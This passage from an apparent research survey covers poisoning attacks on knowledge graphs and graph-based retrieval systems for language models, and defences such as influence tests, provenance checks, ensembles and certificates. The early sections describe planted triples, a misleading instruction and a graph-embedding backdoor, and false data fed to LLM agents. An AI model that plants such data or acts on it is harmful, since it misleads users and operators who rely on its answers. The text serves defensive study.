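| GCR | Text | 78.5% | 78.0% | 69.1% | 14.4% |
| G-Retriever | Text and an embedding | 64.5% | 64.3% | 59.6% | 15.0% |

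Random triples did little harm, so the damage came from the choice of triples. The result for RoG may exaggerate its weakness, though, because the attacker used the same language model that RoG uses to plan its searches to predict which chains of relations the systems would follow.

Systems often retrieved planted triples without using them. In tests of RoG and SubgraphRAG, planted triples appeared among the retrieved facts for over 90% of questions. But on a harder set of questions, SubgraphRAG gave a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. A list of retrieved triples is therefore not a faithful explanation by itself, since the language model may not have used all of them.

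Zhao and colleagues also conclude that language models with stronger graph reasoning are more sensitive to poisoning, but their evidence is weak. When they tried six language models in RoG, the attack lowered the F1 score by 36% to 46%, and the weakest model, Llama 2, lost 44%. They tested no countermeasures.

G-Retriever's smaller loss might suggest that an embedding protects a system from false text, and *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. The researchers planted a misleading instruction in the graph's text and asked ten questions about Cornell University. Three text-only systems refused to answer, while G-Retriever and a similar system answered correctly. When the researchers repeated one question with G-Retriever's graph embedding replaced by zeros or random numbers, it refused too, so the embedding seems to have made the difference. However, ten questions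 about one entity are a small sample, and the paper's own backdoor attack succeeded by manipulating the graph embedding.

Systems that query a database directly have no graph embedding to attack or explain. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on nine language models false data from a software company's code graph. The agents accepted false security claims in all 269 valid trials with direct questions, but in 3% to 55% of trials with open-ended ones. Read-only access prevented direct changes to the graph, and letting agents check a second source reduced acceptance to between 0% and 25%. Warnings in the agents' instructions had no effect.

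### How close these attacks are to practice

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also classify ROAR and the poisoning of graph embeddings as laboratory work. The only type of attack they list as occurring in the wild is AI memory poisoning, which plants lasting instructions in an AI system's memory and does not involve a knowledge graph. Their own attack reached a graph in everyday use, but they carried it out themselves and removed the 19 nodes they had created.

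The other experiments skip steps a real attacker would have to complete. Yang and colleagues mixed false abstracts into a copy of the literature, so they did not have to get a false paper published. Xi and colleagues built the threat-hunting system they attacked. They point out that commercial security products already use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, but a product can use the catalogue without relying on embeddings to answer questions.

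Some of the conditions for an attack exist. Yang and colleagues name drug developers that use graphs extracted from the literature. Xi and colleagues note that security teams need to add new threat reports from open sources quickly, which could let a false report into the graph.

An attack's classification as laboratory work is also only weak evidence that nobody has tried it against a real system. ROAR and the federated attack barely changed the victim's other predictions, so a real victim might see nothing unusual. Someone who did notice a wrong answer could easily take it for an ordinary mistake, since embedding models make many.

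## Detecting and resisting poisoned facts

Operators can look for false facts using the same influence estimates that attackers use to choose targets. Pezeshkpour and colleagues reasoned that a false fact usually disagrees with the facts around it, so the model should rely on it very little. Their test takes a fact from the training graph, estimates how much each neighbouring fact influences it, and flags the least influential neighbour as the likely error.

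### Flagging the least influential fact

To test this, they picked 100 facts, added one random error for each and retrained DistMult. Each error had the same object as its corresponding fact. In one version the subject and relation were both random, and in the other only the subject was random. The table shows how often each method found the error.

| Fact flagged | Random subject and relation: first guess | Random subject and relation: two guesses | Random subject only: first guess | Random subject only: two guesses |
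|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 19.7% | 39.4% | 19.7% | 39.4% |
| Neighbour with the lowest score | 16% | 37% | 26% | 47% |
| Neighbour with the least influence (CRIAGE) | 42% | 62% | 55% | 76% |

CRIAGE was clearly better than chance at finding the errors. Looking for the facts with the lowest scores worked poorly, probably because the model had trained on the errors and learned to score them fairly well. This is evidence against filters that remove the worst-fitting facts, such as the one Xi and colleagues tried against ROAR.

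The test was easier than an operator's real task. A random guess was right about one time in five, so there were typically only about five candidates, and the researchers knew that each neighbourhood contained exactly one error. If only 1 in 100 neighbourhoods contained an error, checking 10,000 neighbourhoods would flag 10,000 facts, of which about 55 would be errors even at the better success rate. Many of the others would be true facts that have little influence because the graph contains other support for the same prediction.

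A planted fact can escape the test because the attacker chose it for its influence. In the earlier CRIAGE-Add example, the planted fact lowered the score of Sam's link to Joe by 0.33, so its influence was −0.33. A careless error might have an influence of 0.01. If "least influence" means closest to zero, the test flags the error and misses the planted fact.

The test catches this planted fact if it looks for the lowest influence value, counting negative numbers as lower than zero. Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe the test both ways. But even this version fails when the attacker wants to promote a false link, because the planted fact then has a large positive influence, just like genuine evidence. Someone who doubts a particular prediction should therefore start by checking its most influential facts.

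### Checking facts before training

A type check rejects facts whose entities are the wrong type for the relation. It needs no retraining, and it would stop many of the planted facts in published attacks, such as a football club that "plays for" a princess or a payment into Lisbon. It would not stop (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl), which a symmetry attack planted, because one person can be affiliated with another. An attacker who knows the type rules can also search only among facts that pass them.

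*Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025) surveys several methods that grade how trustworthy facts are instead of rejecting them. TransT scores how well the types and text descriptions of two entities suit a relation, which works only if the graph has well-defined types. PTrustE looks for other paths between the two entities and gives a low trust score to a fact that connects otherwise separate parts of the graph. This could backfire in fraud detection, where the first recorded payment between two separate groups may be what an investigator needs to see.

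Source records show who added a fact, when, and from which document, so an operator can trace a doubtful fact and review everything else from the same contributor. Older copies of the graph help the operator find deleted facts, which checks on incoming facts cannot detect.

A fact with a recorded source can still be false. The false abstracts that Yang and colleagues generated would have given each planted link a source that looked genuine. Memariani, Röder and colleagues (2025) point out in *Link Prediction Under Non-targeted Attacks* that checking the source itself takes a lot of resources, because it requires trusted reference knowledge and a search for evidence. An operator can seldom do this for a whole graph, but can do it for the few facts behind an important decision.

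There is little direct evidence of how much source checks would help, because most attack experiments edit the graph file itself. The closest result is from Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, whose AI agents accepted false data less often when they could consult a second source.

### Random damage is a weak test

Much of the evidence on robust training comes from tests with random errors. In *Performance Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Approaches under Non-adversarial Attacks*, Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues (2024) measured how such errors affect five models (DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, MuRE and Keci). They used three larger graphs (WN18RR, FB15k-237 and NELL-995-h100) and two small ones (UMLS and Kinship), and ran each experiment with five seeds. Each training example paired a subject and relation with a label for every entity in the graph, 1 if the entity was a known object and 0 otherwise.

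| What they damaged | How | Effect on MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Replaced the subject or relation with a random one | Clear fall on four of the five graphs, mostly when they damaged 32% or more of the examples |
| Embeddings | Added random noise to the subject or relation embedding | Fall at 16% or more on the larger graphs, and from 1% or 2% on the small ones |
| Labels | Flipped every label in the list | Close to zero on the three larger graphs, even at 0.1% |

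These percentages do not measure equal amounts of damage. Flipping one list of labels on WN18RR adds more than 40,000 false facts to a graph with 86,835 training triples. At 0.1%, flipping adds about 3.5 million. Kapoor and colleagues use this to explain why flipped labels did the most harm, but the table therefore cannot show whether labels are inherently more vulnerable than the graph.

The results for the graph may overstate the models' robustness. The method damages a random selection of examples in each training batch, so an example that is wrong in one pass through the data will usually be right in the next. When 8% of examples are damaged, each is right in about 92% of passes, whereas a planted fact is wrong in all of them. A little damage even improved some results, including DistMult's on UMLS, probably because it reduced overfitting. *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding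 Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is a later conference paper on the subject by the same group.

A model that tolerates random errors may still be vulnerable to deliberately chosen ones. Suppose a model makes 1,000 correct predictions and each depends on a different fact. Deleting 1% of the facts at random breaks about ten predictions, so Hits@1 falls only from 100% to 99%. But an attacker can break any particular prediction by deleting one fact. Similarly, in the deletion experiments on WN18RR, random deletions hardly lowered DistMult's MRR, but the same number of chosen deletions cut it by three quarters.

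In *When Confidence Turns Against You*, Memariani and colleagues likewise describe the random selection used by Kapoor and colleagues as less effective than an attack that selects influential facts.

Adding unverified facts can improve average performance. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues added facts that the training graph lacked but the model already scored highly. These additions produced most of the largest gains in MRR, perhaps because some were true. An attacker who plants plausible facts might therefore leave the operator's usual measures unchanged or slightly better.

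### Reducing the effect of doubtful facts

Confidence-weighted training lets doubtful facts pull less on the embeddings. CKRL, a method from 2018, multiplies the loss for each fact by a confidence C. With the margin loss described earlier, this gives

C(s, r, o) × max{0, f(negative) − f(positive) + 1}

Part of a fact's confidence depends on how well the fact fits the TransE formula during training. This part shrinks by a fixed proportion when the fact fits badly and rises by a fixed amount when it fits well. If each bad fit cuts it by 10%, ten in a row leave about 35% of it. The rest of the confidence depends on whether other paths in the graph support the fact.

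Sharma and colleagues judge that confidence scores work poorly against adversarial noise. An attacker can choose a fact that fits well, and training may make a planted fact fit better, which would raise its confidence score.

Another method removes doubtful facts before the main training. A program learns by trial and error which facts to keep, and its reward is the average score of the kept facts plus α times the fraction of facts it keeps. Suppose four facts score 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and α is 0.4. Keeping all four gives a reward of 0.75 + 0.40 = 1.15, while dropping the last gives 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20. The program would drop that fact whether it was false or merely unusual, and it would keep a planted fact that scored 0.9.

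Soft labels replace the usual 1 for every true fact and 0 for every false one with less certain values, such as 0.95 and 0.05. Memariani and colleagues compared seven versions of soft labels with ordinary labels, using six models, five graphs and random noise of up to 64%. They found statistically significant improvements in 41 of 48 groups of experiments. A group seems to have counted as improved if any of the seven versions did better, which would produce some successes by chance, but probably far fewer than 41. Some groups had no noise, so part of the benefit may come from better training in general rather than resistance to errors.

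Soft labels would do little against a planted fact. Under binary cross-entropy, a fact pulls on its score with a strength equal to its label minus p, where p is the sigmoid of the score. For the planted fact in the CRIAGE-Add example, p is about 0.34, so lowering the label from 1 to 0.95 reduces the pull only from 0.66 to 0.61, and genuine facts lose the same 0.05.

### Adversarial training and ensembles

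Few researchers seem to have taken up Bhardwaj's proposal to strengthen models. Sharma and colleagues found only one study of a defence against attacks on embedding models, *Defense Against Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

The first part of this defence is adversarial training. One network generates deceptive false triples and another learns to tell them from true ones, so the embedding model trains on harder negatives. The second part looks for planted facts by training models on different parts of the graph around a target and comparing their predictions. Sharma and colleagues describe the study without giving a success rate.

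Adversarial training seems poorly suited to defending against data poisoning. It teaches a model to reject false triples that are outside the graph, but a planted fact is inside the graph, so training treats it as true. Comparing models is more promising, because a planted fact should affect only the models trained on it.

Ensembles use the same principle. A method from 2020 takes random walks through the graph to collect overlapping subgraphs, trains a small model on each, and combines their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable models. It did better than single models on graphs with added noise. Sharma and colleagues still expect ensembles to have limited effect against attacks. One reason may be that a planted fact can appear in several overlapping subgraphs.

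Training models on separate parts of the data would limit the damage from a planted fact. Suppose an operator divides the facts into ten parts with no overlap and trains one model on each. Seven models predict Joe and three predict Ann. One planted fact can enter only one part, so it can change at most one vote, and Joe still wins by at least six to four. Voting across models trained with different random seeds gives no such protection, because every model trains on the planted fact.

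### What a certificate would guarantee

A robustness certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a particular prediction. The seven-to-three vote would be certified against one added or deleted fact, but not against two, which could produce a tie. The proof requires a fixed rule for assigning each fact to a part, so that one edit cannot move other facts between parts. Training must also be exactly repeatable, which Méroué and colleagues found hard to achieve across different processors.

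The certificate would be useful even after an attack. If it covers three edits and the attacker made no more than three, then the clean graph is within three edits of the poisoned one, so a model trained on the clean graph would give the same answer. That answer could still be wrong for other reasons.

Splitting the graph among ten models would reduce accuracy. WN18RR has only about two training triples per entity, so one tenth of the graph would have about one triple for every five entities. Most of the ten models would be trained on no triples about Sam or Joe.

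The closest existing certificate for embedding models covers a different kind of change. Song and colleagues add random noise to an entity's embedding 1,000 times and count how often the right answer still comes first. From this count they calculate p, a lower bound on the true frequency that holds with 99.9% confidence. If p is above one half, the certified radius is

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is 0.84, the radius is about σ. The guarantee is that the answer that wins most often under noise will stay the same if the embedding moves by less than this distance.

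On FB15k-237, only 21% of DistMult's test predictions and 16% of ConvE's had a certificate. Song and colleagues also trained two other models, TuckER and HousE, to remove noise from embeddings. This training greatly improved TuckER's MRR under noise but raised its average certified radius only from 0.520σ to 0.526σ.

This certificate does not cover data poisoning. An added fact can change many embeddings when the model retrains, and no one knows in advance how far they will move. To apply the certificate to poisoning, a researcher would have to prove a limit on the total movement that one edited fact can cause, and extend the radius to cover several embeddings at once.

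Certificates against changed edges exist for other graph models. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) covers classifiers of nodes or whole graphs. Its method repeats the classification with randomly removed edges and guarantees that the most common answer stays the same if up to k edges are changed. Each repetition is quick because the classifier is not retrained.

An embedding model would have to be retrained on each altered graph. At 15 minutes per run, 1,000 runs on FB15k-237 would take over ten days. Sharma and colleagues found one defence study, and their account of it mentions no certificate, so certificates against poisoning are at best rare for embedding models.

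### Reviewing one prediction

Since no defence reliably stops a well-chosen false fact, an operator should review any prediction that could do serious harm. Suppose a model ranks Joe first among Sam's likely associates and a regulator is considering whether to freeze Sam's accounts. The table shows what a review could involve for a graph the size of FB15k-237, assuming each training run takes 15 minutes.

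| Step | Methods | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find the supporting facts | CRIAGE or cosine similarity for single facts, Kelpie or eXpath for sets, AnyBURL for rules | From less than a second to two minutes |
| Check their sources | Edit logs, older copies of the graph, original documents | Staff time, possibly days |
| Test other seeds | Five runs on the unchanged graph | 1.25 hours |
| Test the supporting facts | Five runs without them, and five without an equal number of random facts about the same entities | 2.5 hours |
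| Decide | An investigator's judgment | Staff time |

The analyst should use more than one method to find the facts, because each method searches only part of the graph. The analyst should also examine the runner-up. If Ann ranks second, someone may have moved Joe to first place by planting a fact that lowered Ann's score, and an explanation of Joe's score alone could miss that fact.

Suppose the methods select a shared address and a payment from Sam into Joe's account. The regulator asks the bank for its own record of the payment, and checks who added the address and when. Comparing the graph with an older copy may also reveal deleted facts that favoured Sam.

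Retraining can run at the same time. Joe might rank 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1 on the unchanged graph, and 9, 14, 6, 11 and 8 without the payment and the address. If he stays in the top three after the random deletions, the ranking depends on those two facts. The analyst could then remove each one separately to see whether either is enough.

If the bank has no record of the payment, the regulator should remove the payment from the graph, review other facts from the same contributor, retrain the model and disregard the original prediction. If the bank confirms the payment and the address is also genuine, the regulator can consider both as evidence but should not count the prediction as additional evidence.

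If Joe still ranks first without the two facts, the model has other support for the link. The analyst can search the reduced graph again, check the new facts and repeat the removal test. Each round takes about 2.5 hours. If Joe's rank varies widely on the unchanged graph, the regulator already has good reason not to act on it, whether or not anyone planted a fact.
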